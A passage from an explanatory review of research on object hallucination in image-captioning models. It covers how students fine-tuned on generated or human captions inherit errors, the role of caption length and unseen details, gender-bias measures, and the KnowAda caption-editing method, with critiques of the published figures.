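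A simple, direct test would be to have Share-Captioner and its student caption the same validation images under the same length limit. Neither would have seen the human captions, so their CHAIR scores would be comparable, and the researchers could check whether the two models invented the same objects in the same pictures. The existing experiment suggests modest amplification for ShareGPT4V, but the amount for FuseCap and CapsFusion is unclear.

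### How the students compare with one another

Comparing the four students with each other avoids most of these problems. They all started from the same model, trained on the same images and captioned the same validation images, and none was given a human caption for those images. Any differences between them must therefore come from the training captions or from variation between training runs.

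Students trained on these generated captions describe images more completely but less accurately than the student trained on human captions. The FuseCap and ShareGPT4V students cover about 11 percentage points more of the objects in an image, but they make at least twice as many errors per object mentioned (6.3 and 6.9 percent, compared with 3.1 percent). The share of captions with an invented object rises from 4.7 percent for the human-caption student to 13.2 percent for FuseCap and 21.5 percent for ShareGPT4V. The CapsFusion student, which learned from captions only a little longer than the human ones, covers 2.3 points more objects than the human-caption student and makes errors on 4.4 percent of the objects it mentions.

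The students also rank in the same order as their training captions on both error rates. Hirota and colleagues take this as evidence that the models inherit the faults of their data, which is a fair reading for error rates. The totals do not show whether the students repeat the same kinds of error, for example by adding forks to dinner tables because ShareGPT4V's captions do. Testing that would require comparing the objects invented in each caption set with those its student invented.

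Students with similar coverage can produce different shares of faulty captions. The FuseCap and ShareGPT4V students have almost the same coverage, 56.9 and 56.3 percent, and fairly similar per-object hallucination rates. But the ShareGPT4V student's captions are nearly four times as long, and 21.5 percent of them contain an invented object, against 13.2 percent for FuseCap. The extra 110 or so tokens per caption don't increase coverage as CHAIR measures it, though some may correctly describe things that CHAIR does not count.

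Others probably repeat objects the caption has already mentioned. The ShareGPT4V caption of the girl at the table mentions the table four times. If the scorer counts every mention, repetition makes the per-object rate look better, because each correct "table" adds to the total without adding information. The two students' similar per-object rates may therefore hide a larger difference in how readily they invent new objects.

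Hirota and colleagues plot the per-caption rate against coverage for the four students and find a fairly close relationship, with an R² of 0.76. (R² runs from 0 to 1, and 1 means that the points lie exactly on a line.) The relationship is even closer when the per-caption rate is plotted against caption length, with an R² of about 0.92. The per-object rate is more closely related to coverage, with an R² of about 0.95, than to length, with an R² of 0.63. Four points can produce a high R² by accident, so these numbers are only suggestive. They do match what one would expect if longer captions have more chances to go wrong and the additional objects that a fuller caption covers are harder to get right.

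### Length or source?

None of this shows that the students invent more *because* a model wrote their training captions, since the generated captions also differ in length from the human ones. CapsFusion's captions are the closest in length, but they are still one and a half times as long as the human captions and contain much of the human text.

A captioner can also become less accurate simply by writing more. In *The Devil is in the EOS*, Mohamed and Kementchedjhieva (2025) took three captioners fine-tuned on COCO's short human captions and gradually lowered the probability the models gave to the marker that ends a caption, without supplying new captions or rewarding accuracy. Average caption length rose from about 10–12 words to 21–39, depending on the model and the test set. The longer captions contained more relevant details, but also more hallucinations. These models were not fine-tuned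 on long generated captions, so length alone could explain at least part of the gap between Hirota and colleagues' students.

*Metric-Driven Reinforcement Learning for Object Hallucination Reduction in LVLM-Based Image Captioning* (2026) likewise found more hallucination in long captions than in short ones from the same models. It calls this "amplification", but the comparison is not between a student model and its training data.

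A better captioner can write longer captions with fewer errors per detail. Zhang and colleagues compared their captioner with CapsFusion on the same images and texts. Its captions were 3.5 times as long and contained 267 percent more details, yet the share of details that were hallucinated was 8.6 percentage points lower. This comparison covers only the captions, not the student models trained on them. Separating the effects of caption length and caption errors on a student would require training captions of equal length that differ only in how many errors they contain.

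### Gender bias

Hirota and colleagues also measured three forms of gender bias. The gender error is the share of captions that call a woman a man or the reverse. Recall disparity compares how often captions mention an object that appears in images of men with how often they mention it in images of women. ShareGPT4V's captions, for example, mention handbags markedly more often in pictures of men, while the human captions show almost no difference. The third measure, LIC, hides gendered words such as "girl" and compares how well a classifier can guess the person's gender from generated captions and from human ones.

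| Training captions | Gender error | Recall disparity | LIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 0 → 3.1 | 7.0 → 7.8 | 0 → 5.5 |
| CapsFusion | 1.4 → 4.2 | 7.6 → 8.8 | 1.2 → 6.3 |
| FuseCap | 3.2 → 4.8 | 9.9 → 16.3 | 14.3 → 17.3 |
| ShareGPT4V | 2.5 → 3.4 | 24.9 → 30.5 | 17.4 → 14.3 |

Eleven of the twelve scores rise after training. The exception is LIC for ShareGPT4V, which falls from 17.4 to 14.3, so this student's captions contain fewer clues to gender than its training captions, even though its other scores rise. The human captions again start at zero on two of the measures (on LIC because they are the standard of comparison), and the student trained on them again shows the largest rise on both.

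The paper's summary gives an average increase in gender bias of 30.9 percent. The method that reproduces the hallucination figure does not reproduce this one. It gives increases of about 34 percent for recall disparity, 95 percent for gender errors and 143 percent for LIC. The LIC increase is so large mostly because CapsFusion starts at only 1.2.

### Has anyone repeated the experiment?

No replication with newer models appears to have been published as of December 2026. The evidence that ordinary fine-tuning on another model's captions amplifies hallucination therefore rests largely on one older captioner, one collection of photographs and 80 types of object. Hirota and colleagues chose COCO because its human captions are high quality and other researchers had already studied its biases closely. They acknowledge that their measure counts only errors about objects.

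Tests of general ability do not measure whether a model invents more than the captions it learned from. Chen and colleagues trained two otherwise identical models on 558,000 images, one with captions from BLIP and the other with captions from Share-Captioner. The second model scored higher on two broad tests of image understanding, with 68.3 percent against 66.2 on MMBench and 68.9 percent against 66.9 on SEED-Bench. But both tests consist of questions about images, and good answers are weak evidence of accurate captions. Training on ShareGPT4V captions can improve a model's answers and still teach it to invent something in a fifth of the captions it writes.

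A newer student might do better than BLIP because it can recognise more of what a detailed caption mentions, or worse because a stronger language model can write fluent descriptions while relying little on the image. Hirota and colleagues' figures cannot show which would happen, since all four of their students began as the same model.

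## How does fine-tuning teach a model to describe things that are not there?

A student model can learn to invent details from both false and true captions. If its training captions mention things that are not in the images, it learns to do the same. If the captions are correct but include details it can't make out in the images, it learns to guess such details from the surrounding words. Removing every false statement from the captions may therefore not stop the student from inventing things.

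Both behaviors come from the training loss, which rewards the student for predicting the next word of the caption, regardless of how it does so.

### Why students copy some errors and not others

A student doesn't usually store each caption separately. It learns how likely a word is, given the words so far and what it can make out in the image. Take a group of images that look alike to the student, and suppose that a share q of their captions mention a microwave. If the student gives this mention a probability of p, its average loss on that choice is

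−q log p − (1 − q) log(1 − p),

which is smallest when p = q. The student therefore does best by learning how often the captions mention a microwave, whether or not they are right.

An invented example shows why the pattern of errors matters. Suppose that 1,000 training images contain no microwave, but 120 of their captions (12 percent) mention one. The errors may be spread evenly over all the images or confined to 200 kitchen scenes. After training, the student captions 1,000 new images of the same kind. For each image, it can mention a microwave or leave it out. It either picks the likelier option every time or samples, choosing each option in proportion to its probability.

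| | Errors spread evenly | Errors in 120 of 200 kitchens |
|---|---|---|
| Probability the student learns | 12% for every image | 60% for kitchens, 0% elsewhere |
| False microwaves if it picks the likelier option | 0 (0%) | 200 (20%) |
| False microwaves if it samples | about 120 (12%) | about 120 (12%) |

A student that always picks the more likely option leaves out errors that follow no pattern, so its captions are more accurate than its training data. If the same number of errors all fall in captions of 200 kitchens, 60 percent of those captions mention a microwave, and the student amplifies the error by putting a microwave in every kitchen. If there were 300 kitchens, only 40 percent of the captions would mention a microwave, and the student would mention none. A student that samples keeps the original error rate in all these cases.

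A real captioner chooses among many thousands of tokens, so "microwave" can be the most likely next word even when its probability is well below half. A long caption also gives the captioner several chances to mention a microwave.

Research on text-only models supports the idea that a student learns the proportions in its training data. Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on multiple-choice questions with answers from A to D. Of the training questions unfamiliar to the model, half had the answer B and half had C. As new questions became less familiar, the model's probabilities for B and C each moved towards 50 percent.

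The way a model picks its words can also affect whether a less likely answer ever appears. *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (Gekhman, Yona and colleagues, 2024) tested the language model PaLM 2 on factual questions before fine-tuning it. For 17 percent of the questions, the model never gave the right answer when it always chose the most likely token, but sometimes did when it sampled. No published study appears to have compared these two methods in a captioner trained on captions with a known error rate, so the microwave example remains untested.

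### Where regular errors come from

One source of hallucinated details is the language prior, a model's tendency to write what usually goes together in text, whatever the image shows. *Is Your Text-to-Image Model Robust to Caption Noise?* (2024) cites a caption that mentions envelopes and adds that they are "likely for mailing purposes". Envelopes and mailing often appear together in text, so other pictures of envelopes may well prompt the same addition. The paper also reports that captioning models differ in the kinds of error they tend to make. If all the captions come from one captioner, the student model's training data will therefore repeat the same kinds of error.

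Fixed templates are another likely source of hallucination. In *Exploring Causes and Mitigation of Hallucinations in Large Vision Language Models*, Sun, Atarashi and colleagues (2025) observed that LLaVA-1.5 tends to begin a description with "This image features" and a later paragraph with "In addition to". To complete the later phrase, the model needs something more to describe, even if the picture shows only a bird on a plain background. Sun and colleagues suggest that the model may complete such patterns even when this makes the description less accurate. They base this on the pattern in the outputs, without a comparison to a model trained without templates.

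Generated captions can have very uniform wording. In a sample of 10 million images, Yu and colleagues counted about 10 million different three-word sequences in short captions written by BLIP, compared with 55 million in the original web text. After allowing for caption length, that is roughly one different sequence for every seven BLIP wrote, compared with three for every five in the web text. Uniform wording isn't itself an error, but a false phrase in a stock pattern will recur often enough for a model trained on the captions to learn it.

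Training on more of these BLIP captions also gave worse results. When Yu and colleagues increased the training set from 10 million to 100 million pairs, the CIDEr score on COCO fell from 102.5 to 96.9 for models trained on the BLIP captions and rose from 75.1 to 85.5 for those trained on web text. CIDEr measures similarity to human captions, so the fall doesn't show that hallucination increased.

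### Rewriting without the image

Mishra and colleagues found that their generated video captions improved retrieval compared with captions from users, but lowered accuracy at classifying videos. They suspected that repetitive wording caused the drop, so they had a language model rewrite the captions.

Yu and colleagues give an example of an error from LaCLIP, a method in which a language model rewrites web text without seeing the image. One image came with the text "Wedding Day Blackboard". BLIP described a sign asking people to leave advice and wishes, while the LaCLIP rewrite described a romantic, vintage-style photograph of two people on their wedding day, with the board in the background. The couple is a reasonable guess from the words "wedding day", and other texts about weddings would probably prompt the same guess, so errors of this kind are likely to follow a pattern.

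To test the effect on student models, Yu and colleagues trained otherwise identical models on 10 million images with different captions. The table gives the models' CIDEr scores on four sets of test images.

| Training captions | COCO | NoCaps | TextCaps | Flickr30K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original web text | 75.1 | 64.0 | 46.4 | 54.4 |
| Web text rewritten without the image | 71.6 | 59.0 | 38.3 | 49.0 |
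| Web text merged with BLIP captions (CapsFusion) | 107.7 | 92.4 | 56.3 | 68.4 |

A model trained on the rewritten captions did worse than one trained on the original, untidy web text. Yu and colleagues blame severe hallucination in the rewrites. This is plausible, but they give examples without measuring how often it happens, and a lower CIDEr score could also reflect a difference in style. The CapsFusion model doesn't see the image either, yet its captions gave the best results. The deciding factor seems to be whether the rewriter's input already describes the picture.

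### When the caption is right and the student guesses

Training captions can contribute to hallucination even when they mention only objects that are in the image. GPT-4 wrote 23,000 detailed captions for LLaVA without seeing the images, using COCO's short human captions and object labels (Geigle, Timofte and Glavaš, 2024, *Does Object Grounding Really Reduce Hallucination of Large Vision-Language Models?*). Zhai and colleagues report that GPT-4 added no absent objects to captions produced this way. They trace the problem to the labels, because GPT-4 had to include labelled objects even when they were so small, unclear or hidden that people had difficulty finding them.

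Suppose a caption correctly mentions a fork that takes up only a few pixels. If the image encoder loses the fork, the language model receives nothing that distinguishes this table from one without a fork. The model can then lower its loss on "fork" only by using the context, since a plate, a knife and a meal make the word likely. It learns to connect "fork" with other words instead of with anything in the picture.

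Another invented example shows the effect on error rates. Of 1,000 photographs of laid tables, 700 contain a fork, and every caption is correct. A student that can't make out forks at all learns a probability of 70 percent. On 1,000 new photographs of the same kind, it does one of the following:

- If it always picks the likelier option, it mentions a fork every time and is wrong in 300 captions.
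- If it samples, it mentions a fork in about 700 captions, regardless of whether one is there, and is wrong in about 210.

Both student models described things that were not there, even though their training captions contained no errors. Sampling kept the number of falsely reported microwaves at its original level, but it can't prevent errors caused by details the student can't make out.

### More data, larger models and sharper images

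In 2023, Zhai and colleagues tested their explanation by changing one part of the system at a time and scoring the resulting captions with CCEval, their 100-image test. The labels of the two CHAIR columns appear to be swapped in their table on data size, since the same models' figures are the other way round in the paper's other tables. The rates below are corrected for this.

| Model | What changed | Captions with an invented object | Mentioned objects that are invented | Coverage |
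|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-7B | 80,000 training examples | 72% | 19.7% | 32.7% |
| | 158,000 examples | 82% | 25.3% | 33.6% |
| | 2.4 million examples | 87% | 23.3% | 47.5% |
| LLaVA | 7-billion-parameter language model | 82% | 25.3% | 33.6% |
| | 13 billion | 79% | 23.8% | 33.6% |
| | 33 billion | 82% | 21.8% | 31.3% |
| InstructBLIP | 7 billion | 72% | 22.3% | 29.8% |
| | 13 billion | 64% | 16.7% | 33.6% |
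| LLaVA with Llama 2 13B | 112-pixel images | 79% | 21.7% | 32.0% |
| | 224 pixels | 74% | 19.3% | 32.8% |
| | 336 pixels | 64% | 16.0% | 33.4% |

Zhai and colleagues conclude that more data of this kind increases hallucination. The step from 80,000 to 158,000 examples fits this, since both error rates rose while coverage hardly changed. The results for the model trained on 2.4 million examples are harder to interpret. Its captions averaged 297 words, against 110 for the model trained on 158,000, and mentioned twice as many objects. More of its captions contained an invented object, but a slightly smaller share of the objects mentioned were invented. The 2.4 million examples also came from a separate dataset, SVIT, so the amount of data was not the only difference.

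Sharper images reduced both error rates without reducing coverage, as expected if the student had been guessing at details it couldn't resolve. For the 112-pixel test, the researchers shrank each image and enlarged it again before giving it to the 224-pixel encoder, so both tests used the same encoder and differed only in the images' fine detail.

The effect of the language model's size is less clear than Zhai and colleagues suggest. They conclude that it is not a primary factor, and LLaVA's results support this. But moving InstructBLIP to a larger language model lowered the per-object rate by 5.6 points, almost as much as the 5.7-point fall from raising image resolution from 112 to 336 pixels. Small differences are also unreliable, since a per-caption rate of 80 percent on 100 test images has a standard error of 4 points.

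### Objects that a detector missed

Another of Zhai and colleagues' experiments gives more direct evidence of guessing. They used the recognition model RAM to approximate what a vision encoder can make out in the training images. In the training captions, they put brackets around the labelled objects that RAM missed, then fine-tuned LLaVA-7B on these captions.

The student learned to mention objects that are hard to see without learning to detect them. The bracketed objects in its training captions were present in the images, according to COCO's labels. In the captions it wrote for new images, 63.9 percent of the bracketed objects were absent from the images, compared with 17.1 percent of the other objects.

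The paper reports that this marking lowered the per-object error rate from 25.3 to 14.0 percent, but the lower figure appears to leave out errors inside the brackets. The published averages imply about 1.3 invented objects per caption outside the brackets and 1.1 inside. Together these make up about 25 percent of all objects mentioned, so the student invented objects about as often as before but marked nearly half of them as doubtful.

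Zhai and colleagues also trained an added layer that steers the model towards or away from objects that RAM missed. In a 7-billion-parameter model without brackets, the per-object hallucination rate was 20.9 percent when the layer steered away from these objects and 26.6 percent when it steered towards them, with similar coverage. Yanuka and colleagues later removed such details from the training captions.

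### Learning not to stop

Detailed captions also teach the student model how long its captions should be. At the end of each sentence, the student assigns probabilities to the marker that ends the caption and to the words that could start another sentence. If the training caption continues, the loss lowers the probability of the end marker, even if the student has already described everything it can detect in the image.

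In *Less is More*, Yue, Zhang and Jin (2024) found signs that whether LLaVA-1.5 ends a caption depends on what is left to describe. Adding noise to an image made the end marker more likely. Placing a second image beside the first made it less likely, as did hiding the first 30 tokens of the caption from the model. They then trained the model further with a modified loss that no longer lowered the end marker's probability when a training caption continued.

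| LLaVA-1.5 7B | Length in words | Captions with an invented object | Mentioned objects that are invented | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 100.6 | 50.0% | 15.4% | 77.1% |
| After training with the modified loss | 79.7 | 40.2% | 12.3% | 75.7% |

The additional training used LLaVA's own detailed captions, so the improvement didn't come from cleaner data. Shorter captions explain part of the fall in the per-caption rate, but the share of mentioned objects that were invented also fell, with only a small loss of coverage. VCD and OPERA, which change how the model chooses words without retraining it, lowered the per-caption rate only to 48.6 and 47.8 percent.

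### Unknown facts in text-only models

Fine-tuning a text-only model on facts it doesn't know creates a similar problem. Gekhman and colleagues asked PaLM 2 each question many times, with different examples in the prompt, and called a fact unknown if the model never answered correctly. They then fine-tuned the model on datasets of equal size, all with correct answers, but with different shares of unknown facts.

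The model learned the unknown facts more slowly than the known ones. When the researchers stopped training at the best score on separate questions, usually after 5 to 10 epochs, the model had learned few of the unknown facts and they had done little harm. After 50 epochs it had learned them all, and it answered new questions less accurately. Across the training runs, a simple formula predicted accuracy on these questions quite well (R² = 0.86):

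accuracy in percent = 36.9 + 7.3K − 8.3U.

K and U are the numbers of known and unknown facts the model has learned, each divided by the training set's size. Learning an unknown fact therefore did about as much harm as learning a known fact did good.

The model also got worse at questions it had always answered correctly before fine-tuning. When trained only on unknown facts, it scored 95.6 percent on these questions at the early stopping point and 55.8 percent after 50 epochs. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) describes earlier work that may help explain this, in which newly learned answers became more probable even in unrelated contexts.

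Kang and colleagues argue that when a model doesn't know the answer, it falls back on a learned "intelligent 'blind guess'", the spread of answers that gives the lowest average loss on its unfamiliar training examples. In one test, they replaced the training answers to unfamiliar trivia questions with "I don't know". The model then gave that answer more often as new questions became less familiar. When they assigned the same number of "I don't know" answers regardless of familiarity, the model no longer gave that answer more often to less familiar questions.

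The same reasoning suggests that a captioner will guess when it can't make out a detail. Dense captions usually state details plainly, so a plausible detail fits them better than an admission of doubt. The comparison is imperfect because a model can't work out an unknown fact from the question, whereas the fork is in the picture and a better encoder might find it.

### A test with detailed human captions

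In *ReflectCAP*, Min, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested how vision-language models respond to captions that may describe more than the models can make out. They fine-tuned two models on 9,647 detailed human captions from DOCCI. They also fine-tuned each model on captions of the same images generated with their own method, which shares the paper's name. They scored the fine-tuned models' captions by factuality, the share of individual claims that are true, and coverage, the share of questions about an image that its caption answers correctly.

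| Model | Training | Factuality | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3.5-4B | None | 64.1% | 54.9% |
| | Human captions | 58.2% | 56.5% |
| | ReflectCAP captions | 66.5% | 61.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | None | 68.3% | 57.9% |
| | Human captions | 57.1% | 58.0% |
| | ReflectCAP captions | 69.9% | 63.5% |

Training on the human captions lowered factuality by 6 to 11 points and hardly raised coverage. Training on the ReflectCAP captions did not have this effect, so fine-tuning on these images was not harmful in itself. Min and colleagues conclude that the human captions included details the models could not perceive. This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is indirect because they didn't measure which details each model could make out.

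In Gekhman and colleagues' experiment, the harm came late, as the model memorised unknown facts. Qwen2.5-VL-7B's factuality, by contrast, had already fallen to 57.0 percent after one epoch on the human captions, and it hardly changed over the next two. This looks more like quickly adopting a level of detail that the model can't support than like memorising.

Min and colleagues also found similar evidence without training a model. Placing three human captions in the prompt as examples lowered Qwen2.5-VL-7B's factuality from 68.3 to 49.9 percent. The same change lowered GPT-4.1-mini's factuality only from 83.6 to 81.9 percent and raised its coverage from 68.1 to 71.5 percent. Asking for more detail seems to do less harm when the model can make out more of the image.

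### Can the model not see the detail, or does it not use it?

A model may have registered a visual detail even when it answers a question about it incorrectly. Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Encoded but Unused* with questions about the colour, material or shape of objects in more than 6,000 images. They trained a probe, a small separate model, to read the language model's internal representation of each part of the image. If an object is yellow, for example, the probe checks whether the representation of that area favours "yellow" over other colours. The image comes before the question in the model's input, so the question can't affect the representation.

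When LLaVA-1.6-7B answered incorrectly, the probe found evidence for the right answer in 84.4 percent of cases, compared with 70.0 percent for Qwen2.5-VL-7B. The probe makes mistakes, so the researchers also calculated cautious lower limits of 77.5 and 61.0 percent. They then increased the model's attention to the relevant part of the image. This corrected errors about twice as often when the probe had found evidence as when it had not.

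These results come from questions about objects that were present, not from free captions, and may not hold for a tiny or hidden fork. But they show that a perception gap, the difference between what a caption states and what the student can make out, can have two causes. The encoder may lose the detail, or the language model may receive it and fail to use it. Higher resolution can help only with details the encoder loses.

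A model can also contradict its own captions. Sun and colleagues had LLaVA-1.5 write 500 descriptions, then asked it whether each object it had mentioned was in the image. It answered "no" about 10 percent of the time, and separate object detectors tended to agree with these denials. So at least some of the invented objects arose as the model wrote the description, not because it failed to recognise what was in the image.

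Training a model to locate objects doesn't seem to stop it from describing things that are not there. Geigle and colleagues added hundreds of thousands of training examples that link phrases to regions of an image, and found little or no effect on hallucination in captions across three language models. When they required the model to give a location for each object as it wrote, hallucination fell slightly, but captions also became a little less detailed. The model usually gave locations for invented objects too.

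In *PerturboLLaVA*, Chen and colleagues added misleading text during training so that the student had to use the image rather than rely on the words alone. They name the language prior as the root cause of hallucination. Veikherman and colleagues' results suggest that it is an important cause, but the gains from sharper images indicate that lost detail also matters.

### Telling copying from guessing

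If the student keeps adding microwaves to kitchens, a developer should first compare a sample of the kitchen images in its training set with their captions. If many of the captions mention microwaves that aren't there, the student is probably copying that mistake. If the microwaves are real but small or partly hidden, the student is probably guessing. A person or a model unrelated to the teacher should do the checking.

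Changing the training data or the images gives stronger evidence, because copying and guessing predict different results.

| Change | If the student copies | If the student guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Correct the false statements in the captions and retrain | Errors fall | Little change |
| Remove true details that the student can't make out and retrain | Little change | Errors fall |
| Use sharper images and retrain | Little change | Errors fall if the encoder was losing the detail |

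For a fair comparison, the retrained students should write captions of similar length.

An easier test is to compare the model's word probabilities with and without the image. Sun and colleagues did this for a caption that LLaVA-1.5 had written and found that many of the probabilities barely changed. The earlier words of the caption already contained information from the image, so this result doesn't mean the model had ignored it. After "a man riding a", for example, the picture may add little to what the text suggests. The test shows which words were predictable, but it can't reliably distinguish copied details from guessed ones, because both can be predictable.

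The two habits can also reinforce each other. A teacher model that guesses at forks writes false captions for its student to copy, and the student may add guesses of its own. This is one reason to study training over several rounds.

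## Are human-written captions safer when they are just as detailed?

Detailed captions written by people tend to be more accurate than generated ones, but no published test shows that models trained on them hallucinate less. Small models trained on human captions made about as many errors as those trained on generated captions of the same images, and sometimes more. With a stronger model and far more data, the two kinds of caption gave nearly equal results.

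Hirota and colleagues' experiment could not answer the question, because its human captions were much shorter than the detailed generated ones.

### How accurate are long human captions?

*DOCCI* (Onoe, Rane and colleagues, 2024) presents nearly 15,000 photographs with human-written captions averaging 136 words. One of the researchers and his family took the photographs, choosing or arranging many of them to be hard for image generators. Some show the same cat facing different ways, or different numbers of apples on a table. Annotators listed the main objects and their properties, combined these notes into a draft, then added more detail. The captions had to set each photograph apart from similar ones. People who read a caption picked the right photograph over four similar ones 97.1 percent of the time.

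For 100 of the images, Onoe and colleagues also had GPT-4V write descriptions of similar length. Raters found the two descriptions equally accurate in 59 percent of cases and favoured the human one in most of the others. They preferred the human description's level of detail in 89 percent of cases.

For *ImageInWords* (Garg, Burns and colleagues, 2024), people corrected machine drafts instead of writing from scratch. An object detector and a small captioner, PaLI-3 5B, described each object, and annotators fixed and extended these descriptions. An annotator then used them, along with a draft caption of the whole image, to write a full description, which one or two others revised. The 9,018 finished descriptions average 217 tokens. Raters compared ImageInWords descriptions with other captions of the same images, using 100 to 112 images for each comparison. The table shows which text they judged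 to have fewer hallucinations.

| Compared with | ImageInWords better | About equal | Other caption better |
|---|---|---|---|
| DCI (human captions) | 47% | 48% | 5% |
| DOCCI (human captions) | 47% | 41% | 12% |
| GPT-4V | 65% | 29% | 6% |

Careful human captions were clearly more accurate than GPT-4V's, but they varied a good deal. Starting from a machine draft doesn't seem to have introduced lasting errors. In a test on 50 images, raters found the description that started from a draft more accurate in 29 percent of cases and the one written without a draft more accurate in 20 percent.

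### Training on both kinds of caption

Yanuka and colleagues fine-tuned three small models on DOCCI's images, once with the human captions and once with captions from Gemini 1.5 Pro, which they prompted to describe the images in detail. The fine-tuned models then captioned test images. Human raters checked the claims in 20 captions from each fine-tuned model against the images, and Decomposed NLI scored the captions automatically.

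| Student | Training captions | Wrong claims (human raters) | Wrong claims (automatic) | Coverage (human raters) | Length in words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaliGemma | Human | 20.4% | 41.6% | 43.2% | 62 |
| | Generated | 19.0% | 38.9% | 67.8% | 72 |
| TinyLLaVA | Human | 51.8% | 53.0% | 31.4% | 100 |
| | Generated | 52.1% | 38.1% | 40.8% | 71 |
| LLaVA-7B | Human | 33.4% | 47.2% | 48.1% | 109 |
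| | Generated | 19.3% | 39.1% | 65.3% | 79 |

In the human ratings, no model clearly benefited from training on human captions. For PaliGemma and TinyLLaVA, the two error rates are almost the same. The 51.8 percent for TinyLLaVA may be a misprint for 48.2, because the paper gives 51.8 percent for both wrong and supported claims, and the two should add up to 100. Even with that correction, the error rate of the model trained on human captions would be only about 4 points lower, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

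LLaVA-7B's human-rated error rate was 14 points higher after training on human captions. The raters judged about 175 claims per model on average. If those claims were independent, the difference would have a standard error of about 5 points and would be unlikely to arise by chance. But errors tend to cluster in the same images, and 20 images are a small sample. The model trained on human captions also wrote captions 38 percent longer, and Yanuka and colleagues found that wrong claims became more common towards the end of a caption. Length may therefore explain part of the difference, although TinyLLaVA's captions were 41 percent longer after training on human captions without a clear rise in its human-rated error rate.

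### Why the coverage figures may mislead

Models trained on generated captions appear to cover far more of each image, but the comparison is probably unfair. Coverage here is the number of supported claims divided by the number of claims in a reference caption. Yanuka and colleagues seem to have used DOCCI's human captions as references for one group of models and Gemini's shorter captions for the other.

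The published figures support this reading. Dividing a student's coverage by its share of supported claims gives the ratio of claims in its captions to claims in the reference. For PaliGemma, this ratio is 0.54 after training on human captions and 0.84 after training on generated ones. That is an increase of more than 50 percent, but the captions were only 16 percent longer. The simplest explanation is that the second reference contained fewer claims.

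By Yanuka and colleagues' count, the human captions average 122 words and Gemini's average 92. (Onoe and colleagues' figure of 136 for DOCCI probably includes punctuation.) If the number of claims rises in proportion to length, the human references contain about a third more of them. Raising the coverage of the human-caption students by a third gives a rough correction:

| Student | Human captions, corrected | Generated captions |
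|---|---|---|
| PaliGemma | 57% | 68% |
| TinyLLaVA | 42% | 41% |
| LLaVA-7B | 64% | 65% |

Only PaliGemma still shows a clear difference. Different references would also affect the automatic error rates, since a more detailed reference gives the judge more facts that a claim can contradict. This could make the models trained on human captions look less accurate than they are, so the human ratings are better evidence of accuracy.

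### Why accurate captions did not help

The likely reason is that the human captions contain more details that the students can't make out, which encourages them to guess. Yanuka and colleagues tested each student before fine-tuning and counted how many details in each caption it often got wrong. Human captions had 5.5 to 6.3 such details, depending on the student, and generated captions had 4.4 to 5.2.

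Most of this difference comes from length. Per 100 words, the human captions contain about 4.5 to 5.2 such details and the generated ones about 4.8 to 5.7. The human captions were therefore longer but no harder sentence by sentence. This fits the results for PaliGemma and TinyLLaVA, whose error rates hardly depended on who wrote the captions. Yanuka and colleagues don't report how many errors Gemini's captions contained, so it is unclear how much more accurate the human captions were.

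Many of DOCCI's details are also small. Its photographs typically measure 2,048 by 1,536 pixels, while the version of PaliGemma in this test takes images of 224 by 224. Lettering on a distant sign may disappear at that size. Resolution can't be the only limit, though, because PaliGemma got fewer details wrong than the other two students.

Min and colleagues' results with newer models on the same photographs point in the same direction.

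### Editing captions to suit the student

If unseen details are the problem, removing them should help even when they are true. Yanuka and colleagues developed a method for this called KnowAda, short for "Knowledge Adapted". It works as follows:

1. Gemini 1.5 Flash reads a caption and writes questions that the caption answers, typically about 13 for a human DOCCI caption.
2. The student, before fine-tuning, looks at the image and answers each question ten times, with some randomness in its choice of words.
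3. Gemini compares each answer with the caption and marks it as right or wrong.
4. The share of wrong answers gives the question's difficulty. If this is above a chosen threshold, the method treats the detail as unknown to the student.
5. Gemini 1.5 Pro removes or generalises the unknown details and leaves the rest of the caption as it was.

The difficulty of a question is

difficulty = wrong answers ÷ all answers.

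In an example from Yanuka and colleagues, a DOCCI photograph shows a monorail in Las Vegas passing above three parked limousines. The student identifies the monorail in 6 of 10 answers, a difficulty of 40 percent, and gives the right number of limousines in 4 of 10, a difficulty of 60 percent. With a threshold of 50 percent, the monorail stays in the caption and "three limousines" becomes "vehicles".

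With a threshold of 70 percent, both details would stay. (The paper says at one point that both would be unknown at this threshold, which contradicts its own definition.) The main experiments used a much stricter threshold of 20 percent, which would remove both details, so the caption could no longer identify the vehicle as a monorail.

A developer has to repeat the procedure for every student, because only about half of the unknown details were the same for all three models. The method also relies on the caption being correct. If a generated caption mentions four limousines and the student correctly answers "three", Gemini marks the answer wrong and may remove the number. With generated captions, KnowAda can delete false statements as well as details the student can't see, so any improvement may come from less copying of false statements, less guessing about unseen details, or both.

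### Fewer errors, but less coverage

The next table gives the human ratings for students of the original captions, followed by those for students of the edited captions.

| Student | Training captions | Wrong claims | Coverage | Length in words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaliGemma | Human | 20.4% → 18.3% | 43.2% → 38.9% | 62 → 65 |
| | Generated | 19.0% → 18.4% | 67.8% → 61.2% | 72 → 54 |
| TinyLLaVA | Human | 51.8% → 34.5% | 31.4% → 22.5% | 100 → 53 |
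| | Generated | 52.1% → 34.0% | 40.8% → 40.9% | 71 → 51 |
| LLaVA-7B | Human | 33.4% → 17.1% | 48.1% → 31.8% | 109 → 55 |
| | Generated | 19.3% → 15.8% | 65.3% → 47.4% | 79 → 54 |

The share of wrong claims fell in every row, though only slightly for PaliGemma. Coverage also fell in five of the six rows. LLaVA-7B lost about a third of its coverage with human captions and more than a quarter with generated ones. Yanuka and colleagues acknowledge this loss and suggest a higher threshold for developers who want more detail.

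After editing, it made little difference who had written the captions. For each model, the two error rates are within 1.3 points of each other, and for TinyLLaVA and LLaVA-7B the captions are also almost equally long. This is the experiment's closest comparison of human and generated text at the same level of detail, but it uses 20 images per student, and Gemini had edited both sets of captions.

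Coverage doesn't always fall this much. Yanuka and colleagues also trained PaliGemma on 95,000 generated captions from another dataset, PixelProse. On the automatic measure, editing the captions lowered the share of wrong claims from 44.1 to 35.0 percent, while coverage barely changed, from 38.4 to 38.2 percent.

### Does it matter which details are removed?

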